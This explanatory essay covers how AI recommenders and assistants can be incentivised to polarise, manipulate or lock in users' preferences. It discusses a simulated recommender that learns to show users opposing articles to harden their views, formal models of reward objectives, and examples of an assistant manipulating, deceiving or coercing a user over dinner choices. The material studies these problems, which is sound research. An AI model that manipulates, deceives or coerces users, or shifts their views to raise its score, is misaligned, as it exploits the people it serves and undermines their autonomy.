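where E is the expected value given what the system knows when it decides. In other words, the system's influence on X makes a difference to its score. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the score.

The proof is most useful for ruling incentives out. The opinions a user held before the system's first recommendation affect its score, and the system would score higher if it could set them. But no arrow leads from its decisions to those opinions, so it has no instrumental control incentive over them. Replacing actual clicks in the objective with clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences also removes the path from the system's decisions, through changed opinions, to its score.

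When there is a chain, the diagram doesn't show whether the incentive is large or negligible, because the arrows don't indicate size. Someone also has to decide what the circles represent. Carroll and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that the right variables and arrows for a given training set-up are often ambiguous, and that it can be hard to separate a person's beliefs from their preferences.

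Kasirzadeh and Evans assigned numbers to the arrows by simulating a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. In the simulation, seeing articles from the opposing side made users keener on articles from their own, a simplified version of an effect reported in some studies of social media. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. These chances could change but never exceed 75%.

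Always showing this user left-wing articles earns 30 × 0.4 = 12 expected clicks. Suppose instead that the recommender opens with *k* right-wing articles, which together push the user up to the 75% ceiling, and then switches to left-wing ones. Its expected clicks are

0.1*k* + 0.75(30 − *k*) = 22.5 − 0.65*k*

which is more than 12 as long as *k* is 16 or less. If eight articles were enough, the total would be 17.3.

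The Q-learning recommender learned a strategy much like this. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session recommending centrist and left-wing articles, which let it roughly identify the type of user. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, despite the poor click rate, and afterwards it scored better because the users' views had hardened. It exploited every type of user except the centrist.

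Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas the deep-learning versions used in industry might settle on a harmless one. The simulation therefore tests which strategy scores best in a world designed so that polarising people is possible and raises the score. It isn't evidence that a commercial recommender has learned to polarise its users.

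They also define what would show that a recommender *exploits* user tampering. In at least one situation, it must recommend something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition excludes ordinary side effects. If a recommender that ranks restaurants by distance gives Alice a taste for burgers, it isn't exploiting user tampering, because it would have ranked them the same way had her tastes been fixed.

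### Where the argument can fail

The argument doesn't apply to a predictor trained on a fixed archive, which is largely how the first stage of training a language model works. But if the developer trains the next version on users' conversations with the last one, outputs affect later data, and the incentive exists even if ordinary training keeps it hidden. A system can also behave manipulatively without this incentive. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models trained on internet text seem to pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating it. If so, the cause is in the data, and changing the objective may not remove the behaviour.

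A system may also lose more than it gains by influencing users. In the first unit test, guessing 0.5 is a mistake if σ² is below 0.25, and in the calculation above, polarising the strong-left user is not worthwhile if it takes 17 articles. A change could raise the score and still be too hard to learn, or a system might gain more from recommending better articles. This is a serious objection to any claim that the incentive is always strong. It is less reassuring about future systems, because better response prediction makes influence easier and a more capable learner can find strategies that a weaker one misses. How much of this applies to a given product has to be measured, since neither the premises nor the diagrams supply the numbers.

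A system can follow an incentive without intent, so talk of incentives isn't misleading even if programs of this kind don't want anything. The argument needs only that training favours whatever scores well. In the first unit test, each learner just stores two guesses and adjusts them after every error, but with the copying step, the population reliably ends up giving up accuracy now for easier predictions later. The lack of intent does matter for detecting the behaviour, because there may be no plan inside the system to find.

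### Incentives from training and instructions from advertisers

In the examples so far, the system's builders wanted clicks or accurate predictions, and changes in users were a by-product. An operator can also want to change users. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, trained one recommender with rewards meant to polarise simulated users and another with rewards meant to bring them closer together. Anyone who reads those reward functions can see the intended influence, whereas the reward function in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation is based only on clicks.

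With a language model, a written instruction from the operator may be enough, without any training. The "hidden incentives" in the PUPPET experiment were written instructions, and GPT-4o's training need not have rewarded those aims. PUPPET is therefore evidence that an instructed model can influence people, but it provides little evidence about whether training would lead a model to do so unprompted.

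Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus all carried ads by early 2026, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, and ChatGPT followed in February. By October, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT, which had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear below the answers, and Plus, Pro and Business subscribers don't see them. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says the company selects ads for "expected relevance and outcomes", using the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, information from the user's other ChatGPT activity. Advertisers can have a campaign optimised for views, clicks or conversions such as purchases. The ad system's score therefore depends on what users do, and a user model helps to raise it.

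Whether the answers come under the same pressure depends on how OpenAI trains and selects the model that writes them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the ad system runs on separate models and code, and OpenAI maintains that ads do not influence answers. If OpenAI also ignores ad results when training the answering model, the model isn't rewarded for persuading users to click ads. But if the company chose between versions of the assistant partly by ad revenue, it would favour answers that leave people readier to buy, even with separate code. There is no public evidence that OpenAI does this, but outsiders have little means of checking. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* similarly complains that users can't audit whether a response has been tilted towards a product.

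Since September 2026, OpenAI has also been testing what its *Reimagining advertising with AI* calls Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. If Alice clicked on a burger chain's ad, she might discuss dinner with an agent whose sponsor has a commercial incentive to sell her a burger, even if OpenAI had carefully kept that incentive out of ChatGPT's own training.

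## When a system would preserve a person's goals and when it would change them

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 formal model can be used to work out when an objective favours changing a person and when it favours lock-in. In small invented cases the results are definite, and some are surprising. An objective tied to a person's original goals can lead a system to change the person, while one tied to their present satisfaction can lead it to keep them as they are.

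### A model in which the person's judgement can change

Standard reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function, R(s, a, s′), which scores the step from state s to state s′ by way of action a. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state the person could be in. They call the result a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.) It has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

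- S is the set of situations the outside world can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can reach, and θ is any one of them.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in situation s with the person in state θ, leads to situation s′ and cognitive state θ′. An action can therefore change the person as well as the world.
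- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person in state θ would give to a step.

Any of these reward functions can score any step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different state. After dinner, Alice has views on what the assistant should do when she is hungry, but she may disagree with them once she is hungry. The model doesn't specify which score to use, so a designer has to add a rule, U(ξ), that gives a single number to a whole history ξ of situations, cognitive states and actions.

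Sometimes the choice of rule hardly matters, because one policy is best by everyone's lights. When there is no such policy, the DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous*. Formally, no policy π maximises the expected total

E[Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

for every θ in Θ at once, where the sum runs over all the steps up to the horizon H and the same θ judges all of them. It takes only two possible selves with different favourite policies to make a case ambiguous.

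Treating the person's mood and opinions as part of the situation, so that a single reward function covers everything, doesn't avoid the problem. Someone still has to decide how that function scores a step that changes the person. One option is to let the person as they are at each moment score that moment, but this has problems of its own.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his natural state, or leaves him there. Bob scores the two actions as follows:

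| | System shows conspiracy content | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he became a believer, while Bob the believer wants the system always to show it. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the developers use *real-time reward*, where the Bob of each moment scores what happens at that moment. This is roughly what a recommender does if reinforcement learning trains it on clicks, since each click comes from the user as they are at the time. The first exposure costs 100, because natural Bob is the one who scores it. Every later exposure earns 100 from a Bob who has come round. Over H steps, constant exposure gives

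−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

while leaving him alone gives 10H. With a horizon of two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so the system should leave him alone. With three they are 100 and 30, and converting him is the best policy from then on.

Real-time reward also favours keeping Bob converted, because he would drift back if the system stopped, and the system would then lose reward. So the same objective favours changing Bob while he is sceptical and keeping him as he is once he believes.

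A defender of real-time reward could argue that natural Bob should have scored conversion at −1,000 rather than −100 if it is really so bad. With that score, real-time reward would favor conversion only at horizons of 13 steps or more. Natural Bob could keep lowering his score as the horizon grew, but Bob the believer could raise his in response, and Carroll and colleagues see no point at which this would stop. Adding the scores together also assumes that 100 points from one Bob mean the same as 100 points from the other.

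Another of their examples shows the problem with that assumption more clearly. A person in their original state gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. In the influenced state, they give 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone, by the same 5 points. But over ten steps, leaving the person alone earns 50 points, while influencing them for nine steps and stopping on the tenth earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Real-time reward favours a policy that both selves oppose, because it moves the person into a state where they give everything higher scores.

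### Fixing the judgement at the start

A natural way to try to remove the incentive is to ignore any change of mind. *Initial reward* does this by scoring every step according to the person's first cognitive state, θ₀. A developer might implement it by learning what someone wants, freezing the result as a reward model, and training an assistant on it over long conversations.

Relying on the scores Bob gives when the developer asks works well if he starts out sceptical of conspiracy theories. Doing nothing earns 10 a step and showing him conspiracy videos loses 100, so the system does nothing. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer asks, showing him the videos earns 100 a step and doing nothing loses 100. If a friend then convinces him that the theories are false, he would score the next conspiracy video at −100. But the system is still using his old scores, so its best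 policy is to show the video and turn him back into a believer.

This is a formal demonstration of lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months may not fix it, because if the system has already brought him back by the time the developer asks, he will say he wants more of the same.

The system in this example doesn't need Bob to believe anything. It earns 100 for showing the content whatever he thinks of it, so his relapse is a side effect. By the causal test of Everitt and colleagues, there would be no instrumental control incentive over his opinions. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition. An objective creates an incentive for influence, in their sense, if every optimal policy gives the person's cognitive states a different course from the one they would have followed under inaction:

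P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

Here π* is any optimal policy and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing ("no operation"). The definition includes accidental effects, which matter to Bob as much as deliberate ones.

Optimizing for initial reward can also favor preserving a person's tastes because of what those tastes lead the person to do. Carroll and colleagues reason through a case based on *Overcooked*, a video game in which players make and serve soup together. A human player enjoys putting onions in pots and delivering soups on plates, and doing either job increases the taste for it. The weight on onions, θ, runs from 0 to 1. Each onion moves it to (1 + θ)/2 and each plate moves it to θ/2, so a single onion takes a player from 0 to one half.

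A robot partner rewarded according to this player's initial preferences gets credit for plates but not for onions. If the player tries an onion and likes it, they will deliver fewer plates, so the robot gains by blocking the way to the onions, even when an onion would have helped the team. Under real-time reward, the robot gains by pushing the player towards onions. A soup takes three onions but only one plate, so a player who loves onions has more to enjoy, and the robot can block the plates until the player gives in and starts on the onions.

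### When a person's own goal requires a change

Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The fictional character, also named Derek, has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will find that he hates it.

Under initial reward, the assistant should push Derek into poetry and keep him there. The later Derek scores his life at −10 a step, but only his original self's scores count. An objective designed to serve his original goals therefore changes what he wants, because living the life his original self values most will make him dislike it. With different numbers in the same example, the later Derek could be arbitrarily miserable.

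Real-time reward favours leaving Derek alone, since his years of unhappiness would count against the poetry, while initial reward favours changing him. Starting from natural Bob, the results were reversed. A developer therefore can't tell from an objective's name alone whether it will favour change, because that also depends on how people change and what the change leads to.

### Eight objectives compared

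Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, several of which resemble existing training methods. In the table, R[θ] is the score that the person in state θ gives a step, Σ sums these scores over the steps, and θₜ, θ₀ and θ_H are the person's states at step t, at the start and at the end.

| Objective | What the system maximises | What it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R[θₜ]: each moment's self scores that moment | Moving people into high-scoring states and keeping them there | Converts Bob, and can go against every self |
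| Final reward | Σ R[θ_H]: the last self scores everything | Change, towards a self who approves of what happened | Earlier selves have no say |
| Initial reward | Σ R[θ₀]: the first self scores everything | Often preservation, but change where the first goals require it | Lock-in, and possible misery later |
| Natural-shifts reward | Each step scored by the selves the person would probably have had by then without the system | Following the person's natural development, but sometimes change | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
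| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R[θₜ], using only policies that leave the person's development as it would have been | Neither change nor preservation, and often inaction | Rules out helpful influence |
| Myopic reward | R[θₜ] for the next step only | Whatever scores well now, including quick changes | Ignores later harm, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ R[θ*]: one chosen self, θ*, scores everything | Depends on the choice of θ* | Someone has to choose, and serving θ* may still change the person away from it |
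| ParetoUD | A policy that no self ranks below inaction and that cannot be improved for one self except at another's expense | Inaction, unless all the selves agree on something better | Often permits nothing useful |

Final reward leaves the system most free to change a person's goals. Even with a horizon of one step, converting Bob is optimal, because the converted Bob gives the exposure 100, whereas a Bob left alone would give 10. The best policy for Derek is to steer him into poetry and stop steering him on the last step, presumably so that he becomes ambitious again in time to approve of his career.

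Natural-shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by letting the evaluator change as the person would have changed without the system. If Charlie would have outgrown an unhealthy habit of thought, the reward gives credit for that change. But Derek would have stayed ambitious without the system, so his natural selves would still favor poetry.

ParetoUD, which the paper proposes, combines two tests. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (UD) if its expected total is at least as high as inaction's by every self's scores:

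EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for all θ in Θ

Doing nothing always passes the first test, since it ties with itself. The second test therefore requires a policy that is *Pareto efficient* among those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for some self and worse for none. Together the tests still allow some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The later cook would rather be a cook and the later teacher would rather be a teacher, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD lets the assistant encourage either career and rules out leaving Taylor stuck, without comparing one self's points with another's.

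Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid influencing either Bob or Derek, whatever the designer's other choices. But they also avoid influencing Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she wants them, including the ones she would resist when tired. Her scores are the same as those in Bob's table, with "nudge" in place of "show conspiracy content", so no rule based only on the states, actions and scores can nudge Diana without also showing Bob conspiracy content. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right choice may not be identifiable from the formal structure. Telling the cases apart requires a view on which changes of mind are legitimate.

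Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Their claim that inaction always satisfies it is slightly too strong, because inaction passes the first test but can fail the second, as it does for Taylor. Their practical worry is still valid, and Carroll and colleagues share it. A tutor or therapist could do little if they first needed the consent of every person their client might become.

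Kanwal and Tran would instead have a system improve the person's estimated well-being within set limits. One limit caps how far the system may shift the person's preferences or beliefs. Another caps the conflict it may create between the person's short-term wants and longer-term values. A third requires that the person, looking back at the end, not be too dissatisfied with how things went. On its own, the third limit would allow Bob's conversion, because Bob is delighted with it afterward. The cap on shifting his preferences or beliefs would have to prevent it, but Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a sketch and don't specify where to set that cap.

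### How far ahead the system looks

Bob's conversion brought a gain only from the third step, which suggests that a short horizon would protect people. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about long horizons. It covers cases with a finite number of situations and two cognitive states, original and changed, where nothing happens by chance, a particular action causes the change, and the change is permanent. If the system can get a higher average real-time reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough.

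Changing the person loses the system a fixed amount of reward, C, but afterwards the system gains g more per step than it would have otherwise. Over H steps the net gain is about gH − C. If g is above zero, this becomes positive once H is large enough, however large C is. Bob's case isn't strictly covered, because he recovers if left alone, but the arithmetic is the same. With g at 90 and C at 200, the system breaks even after 200/90, or about 2.2, steps.

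If Alice is already in the state where the system scores highest, a long horizon gives the system an incentive to keep her there. The theorem doesn't imply that people always have a higher-scoring state to move to.

Clickbait is a case where the short horizon is worse. A misleading headline gets a click today, but the reader becomes disillusioned and clicks less afterwards. As an invented example, suppose ordinary news gives the system a reward of 5, clickbait gives 8, and anything shown to a disillusioned reader gives 1. A system with a one-step horizon picks clickbait. With a two-step horizon, clickbait followed by anything totals 9, while news followed by clickbait totals 13, so the system puts off the clickbait until the second step. If it makes a new two-step plan at every step, it keeps showing news, because each plan leaves the clickbait for the next step. Carroll and colleagues report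 that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

So lengthening the horizon can make new kinds of influence possible, make slow kinds worthwhile, and make the long-term damage of quick kinds count. These effects can combine. In one of the paper's constructed examples, doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step, while influence earns −10 on each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested at 5 and 20 would conclude that the objective was safe. A longer horizon could also replace one problem with another, for instance by removing clickbait but making it worthwhile to get users addicted.

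It can be hard to know what a system's horizon is. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, setting the discount factor to zero didn't reliably produce short-sighted behaviour, and Carroll and colleagues describe another way a system can end up with a long horizon. A video site may choose each video by its predicted effect on watch time for the whole session. The site plans only one step ahead, but the prediction reflects everything that tends to happen later in the session, including how the site's later recommendations affect the viewer. If the company repeatedly retrains the predictor on data from the system's latest version, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the same policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. An actual site might never reach that policy, because real viewers and catalogues keep changing.

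### Predictable in new ways or in old ones

An objective that rewards only accurate prediction gives no weight to whether the person is satisfied, or even clicks. A small calculation shows that it can favour either preserving the person's goals or changing them.

Suppose a system has to guess each Friday whether Alice will order a burger. If she orders one with probability p, its best guess is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. At p = 0.5 it is right half the time. At 0.9 it is right 90% of the time, and at 0.1 it does equally well by always guessing no. If Alice is at 0.5, the system can become more accurate by moving her towards always ordering or towards never ordering, and either works equally well. If she is at 0.9 and thinking of taking up cooking, it stays accurate by keeping her in the habit. A system built to predict accurately can therefore benefit from discouraging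 any period of experiment in a person's life, because people who are trying things out are hard to predict.

Most discussion has focused on systems pushing users towards new, predictable states. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), for example, describes making users more predictable as a form of the manipulation that its method is designed to prevent. A system could predict users just as accurately by preserving their old habits, and this might often be easier, since it would only have to stop recommending anything new. No experiment has yet tested this inference from the system's objective.

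A designer can remove a system's incentive to change people without giving it an incentive to keep them the same. Krueger and colleagues make this point in a footnote and say that simply removing the incentive is often preferable, because nobody should want a system that stops people from changing their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. Suppose one recommender earns more if Alice comes to like burgers, a second earns the same whatever she comes to like, and a third is penalized whenever her tastes change. If Alice reads a persuasive book about vegetarian cooking, the third has an incentive to distract her from it, but the second does not.

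Constrained real-time reward requires Alice's tastes to develop just as they would have without the system, so a policy that either hid the book from her or sold her burgers would break the rule.

### A user model that lags behind

As with Alice's out-of-date "strict diet" note, an assistant can hold someone back without any incentive to do so. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study assistants that act faithfully on a picture of the user that is always slightly out of date. A person's values V, the assistant's model of them M, and the values that would best suit the person's circumstances E are all points in a space. At each step the model moves a fraction λ of the way towards the person's current values. The person moves a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's model, under its influence, and a fraction w towards E, by learning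 from experience:

change in M = λ(V − M)

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The full simulation adds random exploration and the influence of neighbours. If circumstances drift at a steady speed, the equations settle into a pattern where the person trails behind by a constant distance. Expressed as the number of steps by which they are late, it is

(1/w)(1 + α/λ)

With the paper's default values (w = 0.05, α = 0.1, λ = 0.1), the person is 40 steps late. With no assistant, α is zero and the delay is 20 steps. With an assistant that has five times the default influence, the delay is 120 steps. The assistant's effect depends on the ratio of α to λ, so a highly influential assistant can do little harm if it updates its model quickly enough.

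Tomašev and colleagues also found a reason why users might not notice an assistant holding them back. In the steady pattern, the gap between the person and the assistant's model of them depends on λ and the speed of the drift, but not on α. A more influential assistant therefore holds the person further back without seeming more out of touch, because both fall behind together. In the paper's model, people stop using an assistant only when this gap grows, so use stays high.

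They also simulated a sudden change in circumstances. A weakly influenced population recovered quickly, while they described the strongly influenced one as trapped. That word is a little strong for a run of 150 steps. In the simplified equations above, with the default settings, everyone eventually recovers. The remaining distance halves about every 14 steps without an assistant, every 30 steps at α = 0.1 and every 90 steps at α = 0.5. Such a long delay could do a person great harm, but it isn't permanent like the lock-in in Bob's case.

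The model assumes that the pull it studies exists, and no real users took part. It also defines E as what suits the person, so it counts any delay in reaching E as a loss. If the surrounding culture were changing in a terrible direction, an assistant that held people to their old values could benefit them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity.

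### Goals, habits and memories

In the DR-MDP, θ covers everything that affects a person's scores, so applying these results to particular parts of a person takes some inference.

Goals are the closest fit, because Bob's and Derek's cases are about what they want. But "preserving someone's goals" can be ambiguous. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and abstract values, and an objective may preserve one of these while changing another. For example, an assistant that scores better when Alice is satisfied might have no reason to change her belief that health matters. It could raise its score more easily by persuading her that a strict diet isn't the way to stay healthy.

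Several objectives would probably favour preserving a person's habits. A habit that regularly produces good ratings or clicks increases real-time reward, and any regular habit improves accuracy by making the person easier to predict. Alice's Friday order does both. Her habit of leaving her phone in a drawer on Sundays is also predictable, but it produces no ratings or clicks, so real-time reward would favour breaking it.

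Memories affect these objectives only by changing what a person does or how the person scores things. If remembering the doctor's warning spoils Alice's enjoyment of a burger, a system optimizing real-time reward scores higher when the memory fades, and it can help that happen by never mentioning the warning. A system optimizing initial reward could score higher by reminding her of the promise she made on the first day, as long as her resolve affects what she eats. Under final reward, what she remembers of the past year may matter more than how the year went, since real people can judge only what they recall. None of Carroll and colleagues' examples involves memory, so these are hypotheses about incentives that no formal result supports yet.

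### What inaction means, and which objective training uses

Natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all compare the system with one that does nothing, but it is often unclear what doing nothing would mean. An assistant could do nothing by staying silent, giving everyone the same answer, or not existing. Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify certain content face the same problem, and have used a newest-first feed, random recommendations, a rival recommender and no platform at all as baselines. For the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues chose ordinary news as the neutral action and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. For someone who has talked to an assistant every day since the age of twelve, there may be no sensible way to say what they would have been like without it.

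This objection seriously weakens the three objectives that need the baseline, as well as any claim about exactly how much a system has influenced someone. It affects the calculations for Bob less, because real-time reward for constant exposure adds up to 100H − 200 whether or not anyone can say what his natural development would have been.

The match between the eight objectives and real training is also loose. Carroll and colleagues derive it from the simplifying assumptions that the system can tell a person's cognitive state from the situation, that different people change in the same ways, and that training covers enough kinds of people and situations. Even then, which objective matches can depend on what counts as a step. If each token is a step, ordinary RLHF resembles final reward, because the annotator scores a reply after reading all of it. If each reply is a step, the same training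 resembles myopic reward, because it gives no credit for anything that happens later in the conversation. In either case, training would reward flattering Alice in the next reply but not a month-long campaign to change her diet.

Without the assumptions, training mixes scores from many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues argue that this mixture amounts to a privileged reward that nobody chose, and that it would probably still favour some unwanted influence. This is plausible, but a developer can't predict from it which way a particular assistant will push its users. The feedback may also come from someone other than the person at risk. When paid annotators score conversations between an assistant and somebody else, training directly rewards the assistant for winning over the annotators, and the effect on users like Alice depends on how well the same tactics work on them.

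## Manipulation, autonomy and legitimate changes of mind

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 model does not distinguish converting Bob to conspiracy theories from nudging Diana off her couch, because it leaves out how the influence works and whether the person could have noticed it, resisted it or reconsidered afterwards. Philosophers discuss these factors in their work on manipulation and autonomy. They disagree about both concepts, and most of their theories are hard to apply to AI systems.

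### Five ways to get Alice to order soup

Suppose Alice's assistant is trying to get her to order soup instead of a burger. It could do this in at least five ways:

- Rational persuasion: it tells her that her last blood pressure reading was high and that the burger contains most of a day's salt, and leaves her to weigh that up.
- Nudging: it puts the soup at the top of the list. The burger costs the same as before and is one swipe further down.
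- Manipulation: it has a note that her father died of a heart attack, and it has found that she is most anxious when she is alone in the evening. It brings him up, as if in passing, just before it shows her the menu.
- Deception: it tells her that the burger bar is closed, although it has just checked and the bar is open.
- Coercion: it manages her prescriptions, and it threatens to stop renewing them unless she orders the soup.

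Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, distinguish persuasion, coercion and manipulation mainly by whether the person can see how she is being influenced. Persuasion offers her reasons to evaluate. Coercion leaves her only one reasonable option. The two are near opposites morally, but both are open, since the user knows that the assistant is arguing with her or threatening her. When an assistant manipulates her, she doesn't understand what is influencing her, and if she finds out later she will feel used.

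Like others, Carroll and colleagues (2023) treat deception as the kind of manipulation that works by planting a false belief. They add that true statements can mislead too. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell him about several real, recent crashes.

Nudging is harder to classify. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term for deliberate changes to the setting in which people choose, made to influence what they choose. Susser and colleagues think some nudges are manipulative and others aren't, depending on whether the nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness in people's reasoning or helps to correct one. By these criteria a nutrition label isn't manipulative, but putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, and putting Alice's soup at the top of the list looks much the same. They add that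 a manipulative nudge may still be justified if it does enough good.

### What makes influence manipulative

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

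Some of the weaknesses are biases that most people share, such as giving too much weight to the first number they hear. Others are particular to one person, like Alice's fear about her heart, and a user model helps most with these. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents. According to the report, the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements.

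The main problem with the definition is that a lot of manipulation is done openly. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives several examples, including guilt trips, peer pressure and nagging. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim. Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts at hidden influence, because people who know about an influence can take it into account when they decide. This is plausible for flattery but much less so for nagging, which can wear down a parent who knows exactly what is happening.

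Noggle sorts most theories of manipulation into three families. One holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken strictly, this covers subliminal messages (if they worked as people imagine) and hardly anything else, since someone being guilt-tripped is still thinking. Taken loosely, it covers every influence that isn't a rational argument, including dressing smartly for an interview and showing smokers pictures of diseased lungs. A more careful version, from the philosopher Massimo Renzo, holds that a manipulator uses people's reasoning, rather than bypassing it, so that they respond worse to the reasons they have. The mention of Alice's father works like this, because it gives her something to reason about when she will give it too much weight.

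In the second family of accounts, manipulation is trickery. A liar tricks someone into a false belief, and a manipulator may also trick them into an emotion that doesn't fit the situation or into paying too much attention to something minor. Iago does all of this to Othello. Philosophers in this family disagree about whose standards decide that a belief or feeling is faulty. Suppose an assistant's developers sincerely but wrongly believe that one burger could kill Alice, and the assistant makes her afraid to eat one. By the developers' standards, her fear is appropriate and the assistant hasn't manipulated her, but by an objective standard it may have.

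The third family of theories treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In one standard example, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the unconvinced patient takes it to avoid upsetting him. These theories explain nagging and emotional blackmail, which theories based on trickery do not, but they don't explain Iago's manipulation of Othello. Most of their supporters claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

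In 2025 Noggle proposed a single account of trickery and pressure, in which manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty belief or feeling, or an *akratic* choice, which goes against one's own better judgement, as with the patient who takes the drug even though he thinks he shouldn't. Critics doubt that all pressure works through weakness of will, since giving in to a nagging child may be sensible. Others, such as the philosopher Shlomo Cohen, have given up on a definition and think that cases of manipulation merely resemble one another to varying degrees.

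Carroll and colleagues describe four axes that a definition for AI systems could draw on, and find trouble with each:

- Incentive: systems don't always act on their incentives, and an untrained system could, by a very unlikely accident, behave manipulatively with no incentive at all.
- Intent: one proposed test is whether the system had other options and picked one that was at least as good as any other by its own model of the world. But nobody can simply read off a language model's model of the world. Without any requirement of intent, a single random action during training could count as manipulation.
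- Covertness: researchers can ask people whether they noticed an influence, but people are often wrong about this, and the question itself may prompt a yes. It is also unclear what they have to be unaware of. It could be the method, the training behind it, or the fact that a system is involved at all.
- Harm: an action harms someone, on one definition, if they would have been better off without it. Applying this takes a view about what would have happened otherwise and about what counts as better off.

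### Three hard cases

These theories come apart on cases that an AI assistant could easily produce.

In one case, the assistant tells Alice that it is about to show her a photo of a burger, and that it has chosen the photo because she has given in to it nine times out of ten. She understands this, sees the photo and orders the burger.

In another case, Alice has said that she wants to eat better, and the assistant puts soup in her basket in advance. She taps "pay" without considering anything else, although she could easily have swapped it. Organ donation works similarly in countries that register people as donors unless they opt out. This puts many more people on the register, partly because changing a default takes some effort.

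The last case involves a simple program rather than an assistant in the usual sense. The program tries thousands of notifications and keeps the ones that lead to orders. One of these notifications tends to reach Alice when she is lonely, but nothing in the program represents loneliness, and nobody at the company has noticed the pattern.

| Account | Announced photo | Soup by default | Program without intentions |
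|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, because nothing is hidden | Plausibly yes | No, because it requires intent |
| Bypassing reason | Only on the loose reading | Yes, if she never considers the choice | Yes, if intent isn't necessary |
| Trickery | Only if the craving distorts her attention or feelings | Hardly, since she believes nothing false | Only by an objective standard, since the program has none of its own |
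| Pressure | Hardly, since refusing costs her nothing | No | Only if ignoring the message has a cost |
| Four axes | Not covert | Partly covert, but not clearly harmful | An incentive, but no intent |

The photo is a good reason not to treat secrecy as essential to manipulation. A defender of the hidden-influence view could object that Alice knows that the photo works but not how it works on her brain, but by that standard almost every influence is hidden, including a good argument. Carroll and colleagues suggest that an influence someone knows about is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't. If Alice orders with regret, neither label fits, because all her options are still open and nobody has threatened her.

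Noggle's account handles this case better. On this account, the assistant has manipulated Alice if it gets her to order the burger against her own judgement, while she thinks she shouldn't, but not if she decides that the burger is worth it tonight.

The default is an example of manipulation without harm. Alice gets a dinner she would approve of, but by a method that relies on her not thinking about it. If she had set up the default herself, there would be little to object to, which suggests that the objection depends largely on who chose the method.

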